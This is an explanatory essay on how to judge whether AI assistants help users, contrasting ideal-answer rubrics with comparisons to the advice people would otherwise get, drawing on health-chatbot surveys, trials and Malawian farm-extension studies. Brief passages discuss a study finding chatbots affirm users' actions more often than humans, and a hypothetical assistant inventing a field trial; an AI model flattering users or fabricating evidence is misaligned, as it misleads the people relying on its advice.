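# Judging whether an AI assistant helps: ideal answers or the advice people would otherwise get

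## What does it mean to ask whether an assistant helps?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, which developers first train on an enormous amount of text to predict how the text continues, and then train further to give useful replies. People use assistants for homework and coding, and also for questions they might once have asked someone nearby, such as how to treat a child's fever or yellowing maize. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

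To judge whether an assistant does these people any good, weNeed a baseline to compare its results with. Under the ideal-answer standard, the baseline is a correct and complete answer as experts define it, and an assistant loses marks for falling short. The other common baseline is the realistic alternative, which is the source a particular user would have relied on without the assistant. That might be a neighbour, a clinic, a web search, an extension agent (someone a government, company or charity pays to advise farmers) or nothing at all. An assistant that falls short of the ideal answer can still be better than the realistic alternative.

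### How evaluators score answers

Developers first tested models on multiple-choice questions of the kind that doctors answer to get their licence, and counted the correct answers. MedQA is a well-known collection of such questions. In September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI tool for doctors, got all of them right, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't measure further improvement. The test also bears little resemblance to real use, since a worried parent doesn't provide a list of possible answers that includes the correct one.

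Most medical evaluation has therefore moved to rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one question, with points for things a good answer should contain and deductions for things it shouldn't. A current example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations. Physicians write its criteria, which cover accuracy, safety, completeness and whether the answer sends the user to a doctor when it should. A second language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is roughly the share of available points the answer earned. OpenAI says part of the physicians' work is "describing ideal behavior", so HealthBench judges answers almost entirely by the ideal-answer standard.

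A rubric still only approximates the ideal, because the people who write it have to guess in advance what might go wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted a single clinical error in each of a set of model answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, then scored the original and altered versions against the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. HealthBench scored 0.599 on a measure where 1 means the original always scores higher and 0.5 is chance. The rubrics missed wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds especially often, although clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show how often real answers contain such mistakes, but it does show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer is free of them.

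A third method is to ask experts which of two answers they prefer. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising American physicians compared pairs of AI answers without knowing which system had written each one. The 620 main questions came from doctors' real queries to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer to its rival's about 25 percentage points more often than the reverse. The margin fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, so some of the lead may come from the company's having supplied the main questions and sent out the surveys. A more important limit here is that all four systems compared were AI tools, so the study doesn't show whether any of them improves on the textbook or colleague a doctor would otherwise have consulted.

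### Help as a difference between two outcomes

To claim that an assistant helped someone is to claim that things went better for that person than they would have gone otherwise. A model that the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s turns this idea into a formula. Let *u* be a user, *t* the use of the assistant, *c* whatever the user would do instead, and *Y* the outcome of interest, such as whether a fever passes or a crop survives. The effect of the assistant on that user is then

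Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Every effect is relative to some alternative *c*, as Paul Holland (1986) stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, his account of Rubin's model. Without an alternative, an effect has no definite size. Holland also named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", which makes such effects hard to measure because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, nobody can see what she would have scored after a year on the old one.

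Researchers get round this by estimating an average effect instead of an individual one. If some people use the assistant and other, similar people do not, the first group's results give the average of Y(u, t) and the second group's give the average of Y(u, c). The difference is the average effect. The groups need to be similar because people who choose to consult an assistant may be better schooled or more worried than those who don't, and a plain comparison would attribute the effects of those differences to the assistant. In a randomised trial, the organisers assign people by lottery, which tends to even out the groups, including on traits that nobody thought to measure.

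The control group in a trial is the people who don't get the treatment being tested. Their outcomes show what would have happened to patients without the treatment, or with a different one, as the American drug regulator, the FDA, explains in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). In a drug trial, the control group may receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose or another active drug, and the FDA warns that this choice affects what researchers can infer from the trial. In a trial of an assistant, the organisers might give the control group no advice, give it an expert leaflet, or tell its members to use whatever they normally would. A group given that last instruction is a usual-source control group.

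A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, shows how easily readers overlook what an assistant is being compared with. Participants had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, those with access to Therabot had improved more than a control group that had been put on a waiting list. Critics of the trial pointed out that being told to wait may itself make symptoms worse, as Ben Tappin recounts in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026). The university's press release and the press coverage nonetheless tended to suggest that Therabot rivalled human therapists, whom the trial had not included.

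A rubric score measures how far an assistant's answer falls short of a perfect one. Under the formula, that shortfall is the assistant's effect on the user only if the user would otherwise have received the perfect answer.

### The ladder of baselines

The possible baselines can be roughly ordered from no advice up to an ideal answer. Suppose a farmer's maize is turning yellow, and only one of four plausible treatments works. To use invented figures, an assistant picks the right treatment 60% of the time, her neighbour 35% and a crop specialist 85%.

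| Baseline | What the farmer relies on | Right, per 100 farmers | The assistant's 60, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | A guess among four treatments | 25 | 35 more |
| Usual source | The neighbour she always asks | 35 | 25 more |
| Best human available at that moment | The neighbour on most days, the specialist on the day of his visit | 35 or 85 | 25 more or 25 fewer |
| Qualified expert | The specialist | 85 | 25 fewer |
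| Ideal answer | The right treatment every time | 100 | 40 fewer |

The assistant is the same in every row, but the verdict changes from positive to negative as the standard of comparison rises. A company could truthfully advertise that its product leads 25 more farmers in every hundred to the right treatment, while a critic could truthfully object that it leads 25 fewer to the right treatment than a specialist would. The specialist also falls 15 short of the ideal, so a rule that rejected every adviser with a shortfall would reject the specialist too.

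Real users differ in the advice they would otherwise get. If some of the farmers would have asked the neighbour and the rest the specialist, the right comparison is with an average of the two weighted by those shares, called the mix of alternatives. In this example, we can't tell from the assistant alone whether it helps, because that depends on how many farmers would have reached the specialist. The assistant raises the number who choose correctly if fewer than half would have, and lowers it if more than half would have.

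The table counts every wrong answer alike, though a neighbour's typical mistake may be telling someone to wait a week and an assistant's may be recommending an expensive spray. The 60% is also accuracy alone, meaning how often the assistant is right when someone tests it by itself. Accuracy in use, meaning how often people are right after consulting it, can be lower if they describe the problem badly or ignore the reply. Bad enough advice is worse than none, so the order of the rungs isn't guaranteed.

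Experiments on how people learn about public affairs have found something like this ladder. In studies that Tappin reviews, people who explored topics such as crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better or worse than people who searched the web themselves. Comparisons with scientific information written by experts gave mixed results, and in some cases the chatbot users were less accurate. Much of this work used older versions of ChatGPT, and newer assistants may well do better against every baseline. That would change the size of the gaps, but researchers would still need to state which gap they measured.

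On the rung marked "qualified expert", the same doctor can be a strong or a weak baseline depending on the circumstances. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from the internet forum Reddit to be good or very good, against 22% of the answers that physicians had posted there. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (2024), Jason Collins examined the study's data and found that the physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One physician answered a question about arm pain with a single short sentence. The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers, and their replies were not the best that medicine can offer. But the people asking had actually received these replies, so they are close to a realistic alternative for that group.

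OpenAI, which sells the GPT-5.5 Instant model, later ran a harder test of it. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians still rated the model's answers higher. This comparison is further from ordinary life, where few people can get a doctor to spend unlimited time on one question. Collins adds that people who argue about replacing human judgement with AI often imagine an ideal physician, skilled and kind at the bedside, when real doctors vary a good deal.

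### Helpfulness and honesty

Helpfulness is an effect on the user, so judging it requires a baseline, such as what the user would have done without the assistant. Honesty concerns the answer itself, including whether its statements are true, whether its expressed confidence fits the evidence, and whether it avoids deceiving the reader. A false statement made with suitable doubt may be an honest mistake. An evaluator can check most of this without knowing the baseline.

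An answer can be helpful but dishonest, or honest but unhelpful. Suppose the assistant tells the maize farmer that her plants certainly lack nitrogen, and cites a field trial that never took place. If they do lack nitrogen, she buys the right fertiliser and saves her crop. The answer helped her, but it was dishonest about both the evidence and the certainty. An assistant that admits it can't tell from her description is honest but may leave her no better off. A similar problem arose in the study by Farrow and colleagues, where clinicians judged whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They disagreed most over a few kinds of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, which affect how much a reader trusts the advice more than they affect the advice itself. An evaluation that counts only changed decisions will tend to miss both.

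### Which baseline to use

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed a rule of thumb in *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked whether the best AI a person can use, in a particular place and at a particular moment, would do a better job than the best human who is actually able to help. His main examples were a business co-founder and a management coach. He thought an experienced co-founder or coach would beat the AI, but that most people with an idea for a company have no such person to call. "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody," he wrote of education, health care and mental health. But GPT-4 was then the strongest model available, and he thought no AI could yet do any of the three well or safely. Even for co-founders and coaches, he claimed only "hints and intuitions" about whether AI met the standard.

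Tappin argues more generally that no counterfactual (researchers' word for what would have happened otherwise) is intrinsically more correct than another, because different ones serve different goals. A drug can be better than a placebo but no better than the existing treatment. But if the goal is to learn what chatbots do to individuals and to society, he thinks the correct counterfactual is "whatever people would have been doing otherwise". He applies this to a widely reported study in *Science*, which found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend is more likely to talk to a spouse, who may be at least as ready as a chatbot to take their side. Tappin doesn't claim that spouses are, only that the study didn't measure it. He admits that the general point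 is old, and repeats it because it keeps getting left out of headlines and laws. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans manipulative systems that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and as far as he can tell neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to.

Mollick's and Tappin's tests sound alike, but they can give different results for the same farmer. Suppose the crop specialist is in the village today and would gladly look at her maize, but she always asks her neighbour and will do so again. The assistant fails Mollick's test, with 60 against the specialist's 85, because better help was available. It passes Tappin's, with 60 against the neighbour's 35, because she wasn't going to use that help.

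Benchmark makers mostly take neither view. Farrow and colleagues describe rubrics as the leading way to assess language models in medicine, and a rubric gives every user the same baseline, whether they live beside a teaching hospital or a day's walk from a clinic. This is practical, whatever the case for it in principle. A developer can rerun the test on each new model and see which criteria it failed, without knowing anything about the users. Tappin's standard requires that knowledge, and he concedes that reliable evidence of what chatbots replace, and for whom, will be hard to gather.

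## What would users have done without the assistant?

To compare an assistant with its users' mix of alternatives, an evaluator has to know how many of them would have turned to each source and how well it would have served them. Let *a* stand for one alternative, such as a neighbour, a clinic, a web search or nothing at all. Let p(a) be the share of users who would have relied on it, and y(a) the average result it would have given those users. The expected result without the assistant is

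Σ p(a) × y(a),

summed over all the alternatives, with shares that add up to 1. The assistant's average effect is the users' average result with it, minus this sum.

In the maize example, suppose 80 of every 100 farmers would have asked the neighbour (35% right) and 20 would have reached the specialist (85% right). Without the assistant, 28 + 17 = 45 farmers choose the right treatment. With it, 60 do, so the average effect is 15 more right choices per 100 farmers. The average doesn't show that the assistant adds 20 right choices among the farmers who would have asked the neighbour but loses 5 among those who would have reached the specialist. If the assistant told those 20 farmers to wait for the specialist, the total would rise from 60 to 65.

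y(a) has to be the result for the people who would have used source a. Patients who would have gone to a clinic are probably sicker than those who would have waited, so a clinic's overall record may be a poor guide to what it would have done for the assistant's users. The shares also depend on the question, since the same parent may call an ambulance for a seizure, ask her mother about a rash and ask nobody about a sore toe.

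### What people say they would have done

The cheapest way to estimate the shares is to ask people. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of American adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Use was higher among people with more income and education, who are better placed than most to see a doctor. The share was 48% for adults with upper incomes and 28% for those with lower incomes, and 44% for college graduates and 23% for those with no more than a high school education. But younger adults, who are less well placed to see a doctor, also used chatbots more, at 44% of those under 30 compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over.

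Most users see a doctor as well. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives results from a survey that this American non-profit ran with the pollster Gallup in late 2025. Of the people who had asked AI about health in the previous month, 84% still saw a health care provider, while 14% said that because of what the AI told them they had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. That second figure is unusually close to what an evaluator needs. (The press release converts it to roughly 14 million people. It also puts the number of Americans who have used AI for health at 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million.)

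*The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 15% of British adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting their family doctor or another part of the National Health Service (NHS), and 25% had used one in addition. Respondents could choose both answers. For someone who used both a chatbot and a doctor, the realistic alternative is the doctor alone, so the comparison is between that and the doctor plus the assistant. The assistant may help that person prepare better questions, or it may give them a wrong idea that the doctor then has to correct. It can also affect whether the person sees a doctor at all. Of the Britons who had asked AI for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot told them.

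People's reasons for using AI also suggest what they would have done without it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). Among those who had used AI for health in the past year, 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The figure was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among those aged 50 or over. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. Many of these people could not realistically have seen a doctor instead, at least not that week. They might have searched the internet, since 68% of all adults had used a search engine for health advice in the past year. Some might have used social media. In a later KFF poll, similar shares of social media users gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as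 a major reason for looking there.

None of these figures measures the mix of things users would have done instead. The pollsters mainly compared AI with professionals, so pharmacists, grandmothers and neighbours hardly appear in the results. Tappin warns that survey answers rest on memory or stated intentions, both of which can be unreliable guides to behaviour. Respondents who ticked "convenience" also didn't say what the less convenient option was. It would be more useful to ask people what they last asked an assistant, and what they would have done that day if it had been unavailable. All the respondents were American or British. A farmer in Bihar has different alternatives, which may not include a doctor or an agricultural extension office.

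### Questions nobody would have been asked

Some users would have asked no one. In the Pew survey, 18% of American adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Among people in Britain who used AI for health advice, 39% said one of their top three reasons was that they weren't sure the concern was serious enough for a family doctor, and 14% said one was that they felt uncomfortable discussing such things with friends or family. In a story carried by PBS, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks said she doesn't necessarily have time to see a doctor about something she considers minor.

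Cases where the user would have consulted no source aren't all pure gain for the assistant, because doing nothing also has a result. For minor illness that result is often good, because the illness goes away. An assistant that sends a person with a cold to sit in a waiting room has made that person's week worse, though it may save a life by persuading someone to stop ignoring chest pain. So the "no source" row in the formula can't simply be zero, and an evaluator would do well to split it by how serious the problem turned out to be.

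Some people too embarrassed to ask anyone would still have typed the question into a search engine, since embarrassment only rules out a conversation.

### What usage logs and browsing records can show

Companies that run assistants can see when and roughly where people ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) states that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This suggests that many users had no doctor to call at that moment, but it is weak evidence that they asked for that reason. Clinic hours make up only 37.5% of a day, or about 27% of a week if clinics close at weekends, so if conversations were spread evenly around the clock, between 62% and 73% would fall outside them. Because people sleep for some of those hours, the figure does show a lean towards evenings and weekends, but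 people with jobs do most things then, including things unrelated to clinic hours.

OpenAI also reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. However, its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so either the weekly figure is around four times too high or the two counts measure different things. Even an exact count would not show what these users would have done without the assistant, because a town without a hospital may still have a family doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse available by phone.

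More than 55% of the users of AQ, a Chinese health app, live in third-tier cities or smaller places, according to Ant Health, the company behind it. That figure means little unless it is compared with the share of all Chinese people who live in such places. China Daily's *In China's healthcare gap, an AI doctor steps in* (2026) describes one user, a 65-year-old factory worker in rural Hubei, who consults the app about her blood pressure instead of travelling for hours to a hospital in Wuhan. Without the app, she may well have made that trip only rarely.

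Browsing records cover part of what users did before and after they took up an assistant. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap doesn't measure how many visits websites lost to ChatGPT, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that would never have sent them to a website, such as drafting a letter.

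The same data allow a more direct test of whether ChatGPT replaces web search. After a household took up ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, but 20 to 30 weeks later they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average. However, whatever led households to start using ChatGPT may also have changed how they search. Shi and colleagues therefore looked at a change OpenAI made on 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with users of Google's Gemini, the people who gained access then used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Among households that had searched relatively little before, searches fell by 36%. Some users would clearly have searched the web without the assistant, but these two results give little basis for a single estimate of how much search it replaces.

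*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which also uses household browsing data, found that after adopting ChatGPT, households spent a smaller share of their browsing time on search and news sites and a larger share on games. Tappin points out that such data capture only digital substitutes. If a man used to ask his brother-in-law about the car and now asks ChatGPT, his browsing history shows the ChatGPT session but not the conversations it replaced.

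### Taking the assistant away

Diaries can record informal advice, such as advice from a brother-in-law. Researchers ask people every day, or several times a day, what they have been doing and with whom, so the answers depend less on memory. But a diary on its own still records what people did with the assistant available, so researchers have to take the assistant away to see what people do without it.

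Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did both. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants filled in short daily surveys.

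The two-week group reported more contact with other people, and their loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more than the other group's. When they wrote about how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. This is direct evidence that people are among the alternatives to AI. But the researchers hadn't asked about this specifically, so the 7.7% counts only responses that happened to mention it, and isn't the share of questions that would have gone to people. The loneliness result also matters for the formula, because a neighbour who gives a mediocre answer also gives some company, and an evaluator who measures only the answer leaves that out of y(a).

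Withdrawal has its own weaknesses. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those with the worst alternatives. Of those assigned to two weeks without AI who reached the final survey, 81% complied fully. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group. Two weeks is also short enough for people to save some questions until the assistant comes back, which they couldn't do indefinitely.

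METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the selection problem in an experiment with experienced software developers. The developers listed their upcoming tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. From August 2025 it recruited 57 developers at $50 an hour, and found that more of them than before didn't want to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thought the cut in pay from $150 an hour also contributed to the selection problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that its estimates probably understated how much AI sped developers up, because the tasks on which AI would have helped most never entered the experiment. A trial of health or farming advice could go wrong in the same way if it let people choose which questions to answer unaided.

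### When the control group uses AI too

If the control group uses its usual sources, the organisers don't have to estimate what share of people would turn to each alternative. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a British experiment with medical scenarios. They gave some participants a chatbot and told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. The data date from August to October 2024. Given the same instruction today, some people would open ChatGPT, and others would find an AI-written summary at the top of their search results. KFF notes that the 68% who used a search engine in its own poll may likewise have received AI answers without looking for them.

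Some researchers now work hard to keep AI out of the control group. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the control group could use Google, but the organisers blocked the main AI sites and switched off Google's AI summaries. They accepted that this made it different from the search engine students ordinarily use. For online writing experiments, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes stopping the no-AI group from pasting in text and asking participants to work in full-screen mode, but acknowledges that a determined participant could still use another device. Few participants in such trials are now new to AI. In a trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 31 of the 34 students in the control group had used language models before, though they didn't necessarily use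 one during the test.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls it contamination when members of a control group get hold of the treatment. If half the control group uses an equally good assistant, a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 10. This spoils a trial meant to measure what AI advice does for people who otherwise have none. But if a health ministry wants to know what its new chatbot would add in a country where half the patients already use ChatGPT, 10 points is the correct answer, and keeping the control group free of AI would overstate the benefit. In the formula, other assistants become one more alternative, with their own share and result.

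For the same reason, removing one product differs from removing AI. Zhao and colleagues blocked dozens of services. If they had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants would presumably have switched to Claude or Gemini within minutes, and the measured effect would have been close to zero.

The people a user would otherwise ask also use AI. More than four in five American physicians used it for at least one purpose in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to American Medical Association figures cited in a later paper from OpenAI. Most of those uses may have little to do with the advice patients hear, since the figure includes writing up notes. In a 2025 survey of British family doctors cited by King's College London, 28% used AI in their clinical work but only 8% used it for clinical decisions. Friends and relatives are harder to survey, but a user who would have phoned a well-read cousin may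 now get ChatGPT's answer through the cousin anyway, perhaps with a useful detail added or the warning left out.

### When the alternatives themselves change

The comparison so far assumes that the neighbour, the clinic and the forum stay as good as they were, and that only the number of people using them may change. But these sources may get worse when people stop using them. A forum needs questions to attract people who answer them, and an adviser nobody consults gets out of practice.

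Question-and-answer sites are the best-measured case, but the results differ. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, fell 25% relative to other websites after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Xue and colleagues put the average fall at 14%. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice about law, personal finance, medicine and similar matters with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. They chose hobby communities because a chatbot can't easily replace the other members. From the winter before the launch to the winter after it, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

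Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when there was no effect to find, but the method still regularly found large effects for some kinds of community. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one where members explain things as if to a five-year-old, lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's launch. They had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years, so the later drop doesn't show that ChatGPT replaced them. Ibrahim and Zaki think that existing trends like this could account for much of the disagreement between published studies.

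That is a good reason to distrust any before-and-after comparison that lacks a suitable control group. It doesn't show that Stack Overflow's decline was drift, because the researchers studied a different site, and chatbots may be a better substitute for programmers' advice than for advice about landlords. Their main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used ChatGPT. By 2024 and 2025 the advice communities had grown by 24% relative to the hobby ones, but by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to put AI summaries above its search results, so the effect of chatbots is hard to isolate. AI-written posts don't seem to explain the growth, because the researchers estimate that the share of such posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. As far as post counts can show, people were still asking strangers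 their legal and money questions.

The evidence on lost skill comes from a narrower setting. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the tool, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. But if exposure to the tool caused the fall, six percentage points within months would be a large drop, and a patient whose realistic alternative is one of these doctors working unaided would have a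 worse alternative than before the tool arrived.

This kind of erosion can make an assistant look better. Suppose fewer people consult the maize farmer's neighbour, so he stops keeping up with crop diseases and his advice drops from 35% right to 25%, no better than a guess. The assistant is still right 60% of the time, so its measured advantage grows from 25 points to 35, although the farmers who use it are no better off and those who still rely on the neighbour are worse off. A trial that year would correctly measure what one farmer would lose without the assistant. To measure its effect on the whole village, an evaluator would have to compare the assistant with the neighbour as he was before, or compare the village with a similar one where few people use AI.

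## How does advice travel through neighbours and extension agents, and what does it achieve?

The maize farmer's neighbour learned much of what he knows about crops from his own fields and from watching other people's, but governments also try to bring new knowledge into villages. Researchers develop a technique and teach it to extension agents, who teach a few chosen farmers in each village, and the agriculture ministry hopes that those farmers will teach everyone else.

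Ministries depend on that last step because they have too few agents. Many countries have more than 1,000 farmers per agent. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) reports an average of 2,450 households per agent in the area of its experiment in Malawi. An agent who visited five households every working day would need about two years to see them all once. More than half of the country's extension posts were vacant in 2009. Only 18% of farmers in a farm census covering 2006 and 2007 reported taking part in any extension activity, so most Malawian farmers who wanted advice had to rely on what their neighbours knew or do without.

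### What each step loses

Pit planting is useful for studying how advice spreads, because few Malawians knew it when the research began. Farmers there usually plant maize on ridges. In pit planting they dig shallow pits, which hold water around the plants in dry areas, and reuse the same pits each year. The farmer has to know how long, wide and deep to make the pits, how many seeds to put in each, and how much manure to add. Before BenYishay and Mobarak's experiment, 12% of farmers in the comparison villages had heard of pit planting, 2% knew roughly the right dimensions and 1% had ever tried it. When asked why they didn't use it, 85% of non-users gave lack of information as the main reason.

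Researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute measured knowledge of pit planting by asking people at each step of the chain the same questions. In *Selective attention and information loss in the lab-to-farm knowledge chain*, they report that most of the loss came early, between researchers and agents and between agents and lead farmers (the villagers whom agents train to teach others). They suggest that the teaching may have been poor, or that the learners paid attention to some important details and ignored others. An agent who remembers that pits save water but forgets how deep they should be can't pass on the depth. An evaluator who uses the local agent as the "qualified expert" baseline should therefore test what the agent knows, and not assume that it matches the research station's handbook.

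One remedy is to skip a step and train lead farmers directly. Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017) tested this in *Seeing is believing?*, a study in Mozambique, where lead farmers are known as contact farmers. All the villages had contact farmers and the same extension network, but in some villages the contact farmers were also trained directly in a new technique. Many more of these contact farmers adopted it, but the other villagers changed their behaviour little. So even when knowledge reaches the village intact, it may stop with the people who were trained.

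Advice may also spread better among some villagers than others. In the project's preliminary results, also published as *Seeing is Believing?*, having a woman as a contact farmer raised the number of techniques women adopted by 10%. The Mozambican result doesn't hold for every such scheme. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and reviews randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, lists nine trials as evidence that training contact farmers can get other farmers to adopt new techniques.

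### Agents, leaders and ordinary farmers as messengers

BenYishay and Mobarak wanted to know who should do the teaching and whether paying the teachers helps. They randomly divided 168 Malawian villages into groups. In 48 villages, nobody introduced anything new. For each of the other 120, the local agent was invited to a three-day course on one technique. The technique was pit planting in dry districts and, in wetter ones, Chinese composting, which turns crop residues into compost after the harvest.

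In 25 of these villages, the agent then had to spread the technique himself. In each of another 50, he trained one lead farmer, a literate early adopter whom the community regarded as a leader. In each of the remaining 45, he trained five peer farmers, whom the village had put forward as ordinary farmers willing to try something new. These village counts come from J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*.

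In half the villages of each kind, the messengers could also earn a reward. An agent could win a bicycle, a lead farmer a large bag of fertiliser, and each peer farmer a packet of legume seed. Each type of reward cost at most about $80 per village. To win in the first year, the messengers had to raise villagers' average score on a test about the technique by 20 percentage points. In the second year, they had to raise the share of villagers using it by 20 percentage points.

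The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common each technique was after two years than in the villages where nobody had introduced it.

| Messenger | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, with reward | Composting, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2.2 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
| One lead farmer | About 0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 | 10.2 | 26.1 |

Without rewards, composting was no more common than in the comparison villages, whoever the messenger was. These figures come from the 2014 paper. J-PAL's summary gives larger effects for rewarded peer farmers, 14 points for pit planting and 39.1 for composting, but in both accounts this group had the largest effects. The pit-planting figures in the table rely on what farmers said they did. When trained observers checked fields in 34 villages, they found a larger effect for rewarded peer farmers than the table shows,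 13.6 points.

Rewards made so much difference to peer farmers because those who weren't offered any hardly learned the technique themselves. The researchers had asked every village to name potential peer and lead farmers, even where nobody would be trained, so they could compare trained peer farmers with similar people elsewhere. Unrewarded peer farmers scored little better than the untrained ones. The prospect of a packet of seed raised peer farmers' scores by about 20 points and more than doubled their teaching effort, which the researchers measured by asking villagers whether the peer farmers had held a training session or demonstration.

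The unrewarded column is probably more relevant for an evaluator who wants to compare an assistant with a realistic alternative, because the neighbour a farmer would otherwise rely on isn't usually rewarded for teaching her. Using the 10.2 points from rewarded peer farmers as the baseline would credit ordinary neighbours with effort they don't normally make.

Teaching people about a technique also did not always get them to use it. After the first year, villagers taught by unrewarded agents scored highest on a knowledge test, 18 to 20 points above the comparison villages, against 12 points where rewarded peer farmers had taught. BenYishay and Mobarak found this surprising, since rewarded agents raised scores by only 6 points. But by the second year few of the unrewarded agents' pupils were planting in pits, so the knowledge test alone would have led the researchers to a different conclusion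 about which teachers were most effective.

### Why farmers like the listener persuade

The lead farmers looked like better messengers on most measures. They had more education and more land than the peer farmers, and they were better connected than the average peer farmer. Villagers also trusted them more and thought they were better at farming. The peer farmers' advantage was that their farms were more like everyone else's. About 43% of villagers thought the average peer farmer's land was similar in size to their own, compared with 34% for lead farmers.

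BenYishay and Mobarak capture this advantage in a model where advice gets less precise as the adviser's farm differs more from the listener's. Let *d* be the difference between the two farms, ρ the precision of the adviser's message, which takes effort to increase, and σ² the listener's uncertainty about how to use the technique before she hears the advice. Afterwards her uncertainty is

1 / (1/σ² + ρ²/d²).

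She adopts the technique if this number is low enough. If the adviser makes no effort, ρ is zero and her uncertainty stays at σ², which fits the unrewarded peer farmers well. Otherwise the result depends on the ratio of ρ to *d*, so an adviser whose farm is twice as different must be twice as precise to be equally convincing. A reward gives advisers a reason to make an effort, and it has the most effect on those who resemble many of their neighbours, because they can win it with less work.

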